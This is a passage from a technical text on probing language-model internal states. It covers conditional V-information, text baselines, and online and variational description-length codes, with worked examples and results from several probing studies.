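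Fine-tuning makes it harder to separate the reader from the model. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the solution to a reasoning problem a model has before it writes anything. They trained a linear classifier on the final state, together with a small adjustment to the embeddings of special tokens in the prompt. (They call this "V-probing", but the V does not refer to a predictive family.) On the hardest true/false questions about long chains of deduction, this reached 92.4 percent with the pre-trained Qwen2.5-7B and 51.7 percent with a randomly initialised copy. Zhang and colleagues take such results to show that the trainable parts are too weak to solve the problems themselves. Most of their comparisons support this. But on easier multiple-choice versions of the same task, where guessing gives 25 percent, the random copy reached 55 and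 57 percent, so training the classifier and embeddings must have contributed a good deal. The adjusted prompt also changes the states that the classifier reads, so the result describes a slightly altered model.

If V consists of a whole language model with every weight free to change, as in the work of Ethayarajh and colleagues on BERT, the claim is that a model with this architecture can learn to predict the label from this text. V contains the functions for all possible settings of the weights, so a pre-trained BERT and a randomly initialised BERT define the same family and have the same V-information. If fine-tuning the pre-trained one yields a higher estimate, this is because training on a limited dataset gets closer to the optimum from a better starting point. What the model learned in pre-training affects how many examples it needs, but V-information is defined by the best function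 in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it.

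## Subtracting what can be known without the representation

Positive V-information means only that a reader predicts the label better than it could from the label frequencies alone. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears in the corpus. A reader might therefore save the same number of bits using only the words.

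The label may also be readable from other models. On the logical conclusions that Villuri and colleagues used, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.964. A frozen text encoder (a separate model that turns a text into a single vector) gave only 0.642, but a probe on the internal states of Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, scored 0.990. So whether the high score on Qwen's states is evidence about Qwen depends on what we compare it with.

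### Conditional V-information

Let B be a *baseline*, meaning information that the reader has anyway. Hewitt and colleagues define the *conditional V-information* of a representation R about a label Y as the fall in the best achievable log loss when a reader who already has B also receives R:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Estimation works the same way as for ordinary V-information, except that both probes also receive B. The first gets B followed by zeros in place of the representation R, and the second gets B followed by R.

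Optional ignorance must now hold for each input separately, so that the reader can ignore R while still using B. A network whose first layer has frozen random weights cannot do this, because that layer mixes the two inputs before they reach any trainable part. If the condition holds, conditional V-information is never negative.

The baseline can be the entire text. Conditional mutual information is then zero, because the model computes R from the text. Conditional V-information can still be positive, because R may hold the result of a computation that the reader can't do. In the earlier XOR example, if B is the two raw bits and R is the unit that stores their XOR, R adds a full bit for a linear reader but nothing for a two-layer reader.

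A weak text baseline therefore makes the model look better, so one precaution is to try several. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared three with probes on Llama 3.1 8B that classify which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were right about the targeted category 79 percent of the time, while classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings each scored about 62 percent. Since the embeddings did no better than the word counts, the gap probably doesn't come from an especially crude text baseline.

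### Why two separate probes give a different answer

An older practice is to train one probe on B alone and another on R alone, then take the difference in their performance. With log loss, this estimates I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y), which can be zero or negative even when R adds a lot to B.

Suppose half of the statements in a true/false set contain a telltale word. The baseline b is +1 if the word indicates "true", −1 if it indicates "false" and 0 if there is no such word. Each half has as many true statements as false ones. The model's state has one informative unit, r. For statements without a telltale word, r is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. For the others, r is 0.

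A linear probe on b can classify half of the statements with near certainty but can do no better than chance on the rest, so its average loss approaches 0.5 bits. A probe on r has the same loss, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. But a probe on both can use the sum b + r, which is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so its loss approaches zero. If r instead copies b, the difference is still zero, but the joint probe does no better than either separate probe.

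| | r covers the other half | r copies b |
|---|---|---|
| V-information of b alone | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| V-information of r alone | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Difference between separate probes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Conditional V-information of r given b | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

Expanding the definitions shows that conditional V-information exceeds the difference between separate probes by H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R), the information the baseline would add to the representation. Comparing separate probes therefore penalises a representation for all the useful information in B that it has dropped.

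Hewitt and colleagues measured how much this matters for parts of speech. They trained linear probes to predict 17 coarse tags for English words from RoBERTa. Their baseline was the model's embedding layer, which gives each token a vector before the model uses any context. The embedding alone gave 90.8 percent accuracy and left 0.336 bits of uncertainty per word. The gains below follow from the log losses they report.

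| RoBERTa layer | Gain, separate probes (bits) | Gain, joint probe (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

With separate probes, part-of-speech information peaks at layer 4, and a fifth of the gain is gone by layer 12. With the joint probe, the gain hardly declines. The late layers keep what context revealed about a word's part of speech and lose some of what the word itself reveals, which is available from the word anyway. On ELMo, the gain fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second layers with separate probes, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with joint ones. This largely supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer looked better because words are easier to identify there.

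For labels of grammatical relations, however, the joint gain in RoBERTa still fell from 0.87 bits at layer 4 to 0.78 at layer 12, and for named entities and sentiment the baseline did not change the trend. The estimates contain some noise. For sentiment on ELMo's first layer, the joint gain was 0.17 bits and the separate gain 0.18, although the true joint gain cannot be smaller than the true separate gain.

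The result can be positive even when the representation is uninformative by itself. If B and R are independent random bits and the label is their XOR, a two-layer reader gets no information about the label from R alone but gains a full bit when R is added to B. The V-information of R alone is therefore also worth reporting when the claim is that the model's state holds a fact.

### Floors and ceilings

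Conditional V-information tells us how much a representation adds, but not how much it could have added. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is how well some declared surface information, O, predicts the target T. The *ceiling* is how well the full input, I, predicts it. For numerical targets, both are shares of explained variance:

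floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The main test case uses small transformers that Garg trained to do meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies. The model receives each study's estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², and predicts the underlying effect. The true effects also vary between studies, with variance τ², which the model isn't given and has to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). O contains the sampling variances, and I contains both the variances and the estimates.

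Garg then tested the largest model on data in which sampling noise dominates. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered was 0.78 before the shift and 0.82 after it, so the drop in R² does not show that the representation got worse. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. With linear probes, the gain over O fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because there was less left to gain.

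The normalised score describes only the model's state, not its predictions, which did get worse. Their squared error rose from 1.03 times to about 2.1 times that of an estimator given the true τ². Some of this increase was unavoidable because the shifted data contain less information about τ².

Garg also computed floors for several well-known claims about language models, using only the text or moves that the models received. The floors for place names use counts of short letter sequences, and those for truth and gender use counts of words and letter sequences. For Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, the floor uses a record of who placed each disc. Discs in Othello change colour when the opponent traps them, but the floor doesn't include these changes.

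| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons, Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender, Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
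| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The scores for coordinates are R², and the others are accuracies. The probes for worldwide coordinates and for truth across datasets do much better than the text baselines. The New York City probe's score is within the baseline's margin of error, perhaps because the names often contain boroughs and numbers. The gender result is also inconclusive because the conversations were written to reveal gender, which left the probe little room to improve on the baseline. Truth probes need to be tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. For statements that one number is larger than another, word and letter counts alone predicted truth with 99 percent accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows very little.

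For factual claims, the formulas for the floor and ceiling have the same problem as mutual information, because an ideal predictor could identify nearly every place from the letter sequences in its name, which would leave no headroom. Garg therefore bases the reported floor on what a fixed set of predictors can learn from O with the probe's own training data. Every ceiling in the table is 1. The shares are approximate, since better predictors could raise the floor.

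### "This model knows" and "this question is easy"

Many probing studies predict whether the model's own answer will be correct, rather than whether a statement is true. Question difficulty is an obvious confounder in these studies. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model correctly answered 47 percent of the questions about earlier events and 19 percent of those about later events, so a probe could do well just by detecting a recent year. Kazei therefore included obscure questions about earlier events and compared each probe with the best of four baselines built from the question's text, its subject and its expected difficulty.

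Predictions of correctness from Qwen's state were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline on all the questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Both differences were within the variation between test folds. For Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples of two public question sets, predictions from the state were 21 to 25 points more accurate than the strongest baseline. So a high score for predicting correctness can come almost entirely from the question in one model and largely from the state in another.

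Researchers can also hold difficulty constant by design. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when compared across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) pairs two versions of each problem that differ only in whether an intermediate answer in the context is correct.

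Text features may miss much of what makes a question hard for language models. Another model's internal states are a more demanding baseline. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether models hold privileged information about their own correctness. Their main target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target, they recorded which questions it answered correctly and trained probes to predict this from an internal state at the end of the question. They took the state from the target itself, from each of the other two models or from an embedding model of similar size. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

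On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. One possible reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones, so a Llama state that predicts Llama's success also helps predict Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

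On these questions, the models' own states predicted better than other models' states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. When the larger Qwen-3-32B was added to the comparison, the advantage in AUC, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA for all four models. On Mintaka it was significant only for Llama. There was no advantage on MATH, and on GSM1K the other models' states usually predicted better. The advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's own attempt to recall the fact.

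The effect is very small in absolute terms. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8 percent of the gap between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score, which puts the other model at about 0.50 and Gemma at about 0.53. At the best single layer, the figures were about 0.48 and 0.56. On the full test set, both were near 0.74, so most of what the probes could predict was common to the models. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the model's states still kept between 54 and 75 percent of their performance above chance.

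Choosing only disagreements also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Because the models usually agree, a probe trained on Llama's states for all the questions learns to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Gemma's. On the disagreements, Llama's success always means Gemma's failure, so this probe would predict Gemma's correctness badly even if Gemma's states contained nothing special about Gemma. This could happen only if some model's states contained information about its own success, so the general finding still holds, but the measured gap may exaggerate how much the target's states add.

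A joint probe would avoid the selection, because the researcher would take the other model's state, R′, as the baseline and measure I_V(R → Y | R′) on all the questions. Almudévar and Ortega use this quantity to compare representations. They call two representations functionally similar for a label, under V, when neither adds usable information about the label to what the other provides. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes separately, so the ties on their full test sets do not determine this value, just as the tie between b and r did not determine it above.

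If another model's states predict a model's correctness as well as its own states do, the result supports the claim that the question is easy for models of this kind. To show that this model in particular has information about whether it knows the answer, its own states must predict correctness better than the other model's do. So far there is evidence of a slight gain for factual recall, but no evidence of one for mathematics. When the label is the truth of a statement, however, we shouldn't subtract what another model's states reveal, because both models may know whether the statement is true. Otherwise we would have to conclude that no model knows that Paris is in France. Similarly, Phi-3.5's better score on the logical conclusions doesn't count against Qwen, because both models may have worked out which conclusions are valid.

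### Which baselines to use for factual claims

The right baseline depends on which mistake would make the claim false. Researchers can combine several baselines in one B, or add them one at a time and report the remaining gain at each step, as Garg recommends.

- Counts of words and letter sequences, together with length, dates and topic, guard against labels that the wording gives away.
- Sentence embeddings from a separate text encoder guard against cues in the general meaning that word counts miss. The encoder may have learned some of the facts itself, in which case this baseline subtracts too much.
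- The candidate answer without its question guards against a probe that only recognises plausible answers. Villuri and colleagues built a maze task in which every false position is the true endpoint of another path, and a probe that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.
- The same architecture with random weights guards against crediting training with what the probe learned from its labels.
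- The question's difficulty, popularity and date guard against mistaking an easy question for self-knowledge, when the label is whether the model will answer correctly.
- Another model's states guard against the same mistake where nobody can list the features that make a question hard. They are suitable only for correctness labels.
- Surface features of the written answer matter when the model has already answered. In that setting, Villuri and colleagues found that ten such features matched or beat probes on hidden states when tested for transfer.
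- The model's own scores for the possible answers guard against calling knowledge hidden when the outputs already reveal it.

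## Counting the cost of learning to read: description-length probing

V-information, with or without a baseline, doesn't account for how many labelled examples a probe needs. Description-length probing includes how hard the probe is to train in the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced the method by treating training a probe as a problem of sending a message.

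Alice and Bob both have the representations of n items, r₁ to rₙ. Only Alice has the labels, y₁ to yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. (Nobody actually sends anything. Researchers only calculate how long the message would be.) If there are K possible labels, Alice can always use the *uniform code*, which takes log₂ K bits per label, or 1 bit for a yes/no label. If she and Bob had the same trained probe, she would only need as many bits as the probe's total log loss:

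−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | rᵢ)

But Alice trained her probe on labels Bob hasn't seen, so he doesn't have it. She must send him the probe too, or let him build it, and the bits this takes count towards the *code length*.

Mutual information still limits how short the code can be, as Voita and Titov point out, but a short code also requires a probe that can be sent in few bits or learned from few examples. Layers of a language model that have the same mutual information with the label can differ greatly in how many bits or examples the probe needs.

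### Sending the probe: two-part and variational codes

In a *two-part code*, Alice first sends the probe's weights, θ, and then the labels, encoded with that probe:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)

An exact real number can take infinitely many bits to encode, so Alice and Bob must agree on a precision for the weights. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that a prior density at an exact value isn't a probability, so its logarithm alone isn't a code length. With m weights θ, each encoded to precision ε, and a prior density α, the first part of the code takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.

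Sending the parameters of a small, well-behaved statistical model takes few bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the number as ½ log₂ n bits per parameter plus a constant, because n examples determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n and more digits would be wasted. For ten parameters and 1,000 labels, this is about 50 bits. But the main probe in Voita and Titov's experiments had about 2 million weights. At the same rate, sending them with 950,000 labels would take about 20 million bits, four times as many as the uniform code needs for the labels.

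The *variational code* avoids paying for precision that the probe doesn't need. Instead of choosing one value for each weight, Alice trains a distribution β over the weights. The code length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | rᵢ)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) over weights θ drawn from β. It measures how far β is from α, the prior that Alice and Bob agreed on. The second term is the expected log loss when the weights are drawn from β.

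*Bits-back coding* explains why the KL term is the right number of bits. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly over 1,024 values, so naming one value takes 10 bits. If 256 neighbouring values work equally well, Alice can use 8 bits of some other message to choose among them. Bob decodes the weight and then the labels. From the labels, he works out which 256 values Alice was choosing from, and her choice gives him the 8 bits of the other message. Sending the weight therefore takes only 2 extra bits, which is the KL divergence between Alice's distribution over the 256 values and the prior. A weight that must be exact would need all 10 bits, and one whose value makes no difference would need none.

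Researchers find the shortest variational code by training the probe as a Bayesian network, with the code length as its loss. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing units, so training also pruned the probe.

### Sending only labels: the online code

The *online code*, also called the prequential code, needs no description of the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, its random seed, the training procedure and a division of the labels into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. She and Bob then each train a probe on that block and get the same weights, θ₁. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. They next train a probe on both blocks, which gives θ₂, and use it for the third. They continue in this way until Bob has every label:

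L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θᵢ}(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

The probe predicts each block before training on it, so memorising old labels doesn't shorten the code unless it helps predict new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that this code length depends on the learning algorithm but includes no explicit penalty for the size of the model. The code length does include the probe's higher losses on the early blocks, when it is still learning.

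Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes/no labels, and she and Bob can use either of two representations, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | A: bits per label | B: bits per label | A: total bits | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 80 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 120 | 180 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 300 | 300 |
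| All | | | | 600 | 675 |

The final losses are equal, so comparing only the last probes would show a tie, with each representation saving 0.5 bits per label. But the online code for A is 75 bits shorter because the probe learns to read A from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov also divide the online code into a part for the data and a part for the probe. The data part is the number of bits needed to encode all the labels using the final trained probe. If that probe's loss is 0.5 bits per label on both A and B, the data part is 500 bits, which leaves 100 bits for the probe on A and 175 for the probe on B.

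### The ELMo experiment

Voita and Titov tested their codes on Hewitt and Liang's task of reading part-of-speech tags from ELMo. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The training data were 950,028 words from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English, and the probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For comparison, they also used the control task, which gives each word type a random tag. Code lengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

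| Layer and tags | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| Layer 0, random | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| Layer 1, real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| Layer 1, random | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| Layer 2, real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| Layer 2, random | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which is easy to read from layer 0, while the real tag of an ambiguous word depends on the context. But the variational code for the random tags is 64 percent longer, because the probe has to learn a separate, arbitrary tag for every word, which takes a larger network. After pruning, the probe's two hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

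Voita and Titov conclude that code length correctly identifies the control task where accuracy fails. However, part of the difference in code length between the control task and the real one has nothing to do with ELMo. Nobody can predict a word's random tag before seeing it, so Alice must use bits to send the tag of every new word, whatever representation she uses. Comparing layers on the same real labels avoids this problem. The variational code is about half as long on layer 1 as on layer 0, and layer 2 is in between.

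Code lengths also ranked the two upper layers more reliably than accuracy did. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 percent on layer 1 and 97.31 percent on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48 percent, which reverses the order. Across five seeds, the two layers' code lengths were clearly different.

Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of the ten settings, while the code for random tags was longer in all ten. The online code length on layer 0 ranged from 163 to 173 kbits for real tags and from 275 to 438 kbits for random tags. The stability they report therefore applies to the rankings and to the real task, but not to the code lengths for random tags.

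A second experiment compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8 percent for the trained model and 95.7 percent for the random one. The online codes were 192 and 294 kbits, respectively. Probes on the random model reached almost the same accuracy but needed many more examples.

Voita and Titov were surprised by how well the variational and online codes agreed, since Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes did much worse on images. But the two codes sometimes disagreed. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the random model had a slightly shorter variational code than layer 2 of the trained model (54.3 against 56.8 kbits), but a clearly longer online code (65 against 55 kbits). For named entities and relations between nouns, the two codes ranked layers 1 and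 2 of the trained model in opposite orders, although the differences were small.

### Choices that change the number

The block schedule alone can determine whether two representations have different description lengths. Suppose Alice sent the first 400 labels with the uniform code and the other 600 with a probe trained on those 400. The total would be 700 bits for both A and B. Very small initial blocks can leave the first probe with too little training data. Voita and Titov ended their first block after 0.1 percent of the data, and each further block roughly doubled the number of labels sent. That works with a million words, but with 1,000 facts the first probe would have a single training example.

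The code length also depends on the order of the labels. If a list of facts covers geography before chemistry, the early probes train only on geography and may predict the chemistry labels badly. Shuffling the list helps, but each shuffle gives a slightly different code length, so researchers should average over several.

The weights a probe learns from its labels depend on the optimiser and the number of training steps. Some researchers don't retrain the probe for every block. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, updates a single probe as the data arrive and mixes in older examples. This takes less compute, but it gives the code length of a different learner.

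Regularisation matters most in the early blocks. A learner that ignores the representations and predicts each label from the frequencies so far would, after three "true" labels, give "false" probability zero. The first "false" label would then take infinitely many bits to encode. Grünwald and Roos therefore recommend smoothing, such as adding half a count to each label. "False" then has probability 0.5/4 and takes 3 bits to encode. Probes can make similar mistakes when they overfit a small block. Pimentel and Cotterell found that with very little training data, using BERT and similar models gave worse predictions of grammatical relations than using the label frequencies alone. The simpler fastText vectors didn't have this problem. A poorly regularised probe can therefore make a high-dimensional representation look hard to learn from.

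For variational codes, the prior plays a similar role. If it had covered 4,096 values instead of 1,024 in the bits-back example, the weight would have taken 4 bits to encode instead of 2. Grünwald and Roos review theory showing that, for regular models with a fixed number of parameters, reasonable choices of prior change the code length only by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. That result does not cover a neural probe with more weights than labels.

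### Does the cost belong to the representation?

If two representations are tested with the same learner, labels and order of examples, any difference in code length must come from the representations. But the difference is specific to that learner, and a different learner might give a shorter code for the other representation.

Rescaling a representation can change its code length without changing its linear V-information. For example, if every number in the representation is divided by ten, a linear probe can make the same predictions by making its weights ten times larger. Suppose a weight of 1 needs a standard deviation of 0.01 in β, and the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The KL term for this weight is about 7 bits. After the rescaling, the weight must be 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the KL term is about 75 bits. Online code lengths can also change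 if the probe's training penalises large weights. Researchers should therefore standardise representations before comparing their code lengths.

One way to reduce the dependence on the learner is to use an exact Bayesian code. Alice and Bob agree on a prior over probes and encode each label with the average prediction of all the probes, weighted by how well each has predicted the labels so far. The total length is

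L = −log₂ ∫ α(θ) p_θ(y₁, …, yₙ | r₁, …, rₙ) dθ

This formula doesn't involve an optimiser, and the order of the items makes no difference. The smoothed learner above is a simple case, since Grünwald and Roos show that its predictions match an exact Bayesian code with a particular prior. If the labels arrive as true, true, false, the learner gives them probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6. If they arrive as false, true, true, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Both products are 1/16, so the code takes 4 bits in either order. For neural probes, nobody can compute the integral exactly, and the variational code gives only an upper bound on the exact code's length. Even an exact result would still depend on the type of probe and the prior.

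Pimentel and Cotterell also treat the probe as a Bayesian agent, but they ask how much the representation helps after a given number of examples. *Bayesian mutual information* is the agent's average log loss without the representation minus its average log loss with it, once it has learned from a dataset d_N of N labelled examples:

I_θ(R → Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | R, d_N)

The averages use the true distribution of items and labels, so mistaken beliefs can make the value negative. For example, if an agent wrongly expects two unrelated fair bits to match with probability 2/3 and uses one to predict the other, its average loss is 1.085 bits. Its loss would be 1 bit if it guessed without using the other bit, so the information is −0.085 bits. For probing, Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors that, before any training, give the same predictions with and without the representation, so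 the value starts at zero. They show that under certain conditions, as N grows, the value approaches the V-information for the set of all probes the prior allows.

In the earlier example, if the agent without the representation loses 1 bit per label throughout, the information in A is 0.2 bits after 100 examples, 0.4 after 200 and 0.5 after 400. In B it is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The online code adds up losses along such a curve, while Pimentel and Cotterell look at the curve itself. They argue that ease of extraction should depend on how much the agent knows about the task, not on the size or complexity of the probe.

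This makes the dependence on the learner explicit, because the prior encodes what the reader knows and expects before training, but it doesn't remove the dependence. In their experiments, Pimentel and Cotterell couldn't compute the full Bayesian predictions of neural probes either, so they used gradient descent to find a single good set of weights, which meant the optimiser still affected the results.

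Code length can help us tell whether the probe, rather than Gemma, is doing the addition. A probe that has to learn to add should need many more examples, and so a longer code, than one that reads a nearly finished answer. If the code is long in early layers and short in late ones, that is evidence that Gemma has done much of the addition. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the late layers might hold the two numbers in a form that makes addition easier to learn.

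A long code doesn't show that the information is hard for the model to use. The probe has to learn from scratch how the model arranges its activations, but the model's later layers were trained together with the earlier ones and may use the same information immediately.

### Does the extra code describe the probe?

Every bit in the online code encodes a label, but Bob ends up with the trained probe as well as the labels, so it is natural to think that some of those bits describe the probe. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make this precise for neural networks in general. They define the *regret* as the online code length minus the final network's log loss on all its training labels. Voita and Titov treat this quantity as the number of bits that describe the probe.

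Their theorem gives a lower limit on the average regret:

E[regret] ≥ I(θ; Y | X) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Here X denotes the inputs, Y the whole sequence of labels and θ the trained weights. The first term is the information the weights contain about the labels. If training is deterministic, this equals the entropy of the weights, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe them to someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure. In the second term, P is the true distribution of label sequences and Q is the one the online code uses, so KL(P ‖ Q) is how many more bits the online code needs on average than the ideal one.

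The theorem requires that

p_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ)

The left side is the probability the trained network gives its training labels. The right side is the probability that someone who knew only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure would give those labels. If the condition holds, the proof is short. We replace p_θ in the regret with the smaller quantity T, use Bayes' rule to turn a ratio of label probabilities into a ratio of weight probabilities, and average.

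Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly and many label sequences lead to the same weights. They expect it to fail when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels. They acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly for realistic networks.

However, the condition is much stricter than they suggest. For given inputs and weights, both sides are probability distributions over label sequences, so each sums to 1. If p_θ is at least as large as T for every sequence that could have led to those weights, the two distributions must be equal. A softmax gives every sequence some probability, so under deterministic training the distributions could be equal only if all label sequences led to the same weights, in which case the network would have learned nothing from its labels.

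A weaker result does hold. The average regret is at least I(θ; Y | X) whenever the average final training loss is at most KL(P ‖ Q). This is because the average online code length is the entropy of the labels given the inputs plus KL(P ‖ Q), and the weights can't contain more information about the labels than that entropy. A large network that fits its training labels almost perfectly can satisfy this condition, because its training loss is close to zero.

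The regret may not be an upper bound on the description length of a probe trained on noisy labels. Suppose no predictor could do better than 0.5 bits per label on representation A, so the 1,000 labels have an entropy of 500 bits given the representations. If training is deterministic and the weights have high precision, changing almost any label changes the final weights slightly. The weights then hold all 500 bits, but the regret, which here measures how long the probe took to learn, is only about 100 bits.

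The experiments by Yang and colleagues don't settle the matter either. The researchers trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between regret and the generalisation gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. But regret also compares losses on blocks the network hadn't yet trained on with losses on its training data, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. They tested no language models or probes, and they leave transformers to future work.

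### Gender in BERT

Researchers have used online codes to check whether methods that reduce bias in a language model's outputs also change its internal states. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and other text encoders for the gender of the person described in a biography. Their dataset contains 396,347 biographies. They report the compression at each layer, which is the uniform code length divided by the online code length. (Their formula has the ratio the other way up, but their values only make sense in this form.)

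In all the models, compression fell through most of the layers and then rose to its highest value in the last. Just before the rise, gender was harder to read from the trained model than from a copy with random weights. A biography often reveals gender through names and pronouns, so this fits the idea that a random network passes on much of the text while training makes other features more prominent.

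The most effective method tested was to train BERT-large on text with its gendered terms replaced by neutral ones. This reduced compression in the last layer from 23.08 to 11.98. For a two-way label, that means the online code rose only from about 0.04 to 0.08 bits per biography, so a probe could still learn to read gender with very little uncertainty.

Increasing *dropout*, the random switching-off of units during training, had a different effect on BERT-base. The model's scores improved on all three bias benchmarks that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used, while compression in the last layer rose slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63. They take such results as evidence that a method can reduce bias in outputs while increasing it internally. This rise amounts to only about 0.002 bits per biography, so it is safer to conclude that gender remained about as easy to read as before. The benchmark scores and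 code lengths also come from different texts and use different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other to measure a gap between the model's outputs and its internal states.

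## Telling what the model held from what the examples taught

When a probe answers questions correctly, its training labels may have taught it the answers, or only where to find information the language model already held. The same doubt arises after *fine-tuning*, which is further training of some or all of the model's own weights on labelled examples. Bringing out existing knowledge should take fewer labels than teaching something new, so code length might distinguish the two cases.

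The total code length can't separate what the model held from what the examples taught, because it depends on dataset size. In the earlier example, the online code for 1,000 labels took 600 bits with representation A and 675 with B, a difference of 12.5 percent. Suppose Alice sends another 9,000 labels and both probes still have a loss of 0.5 bits per label. The totals become 5,100 and 5,175 bits, and the difference shrinks to 1.5 percent, although B still takes 75 bits more to learn.

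A larger dataset can even reverse the ranking of two representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is a *parity*, which is 1 if a secret, fixed subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. One representation is the string itself, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors.

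With d = 100 and an error rate of 10 percent, a reader of the noisy bit who knows the error rate needs no training but uses 0.47 bits per label. A reader of the string who starts with all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets equally likely needs 1 bit for each label that the earlier ones don't determine. There are only 100 of these, and the rest need no bits. The noisy bit therefore gives the shorter code after 100 labels (47 bits against nearly 100) but the longer one after 1,000 (469 bits against 100).

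### Surplus description length

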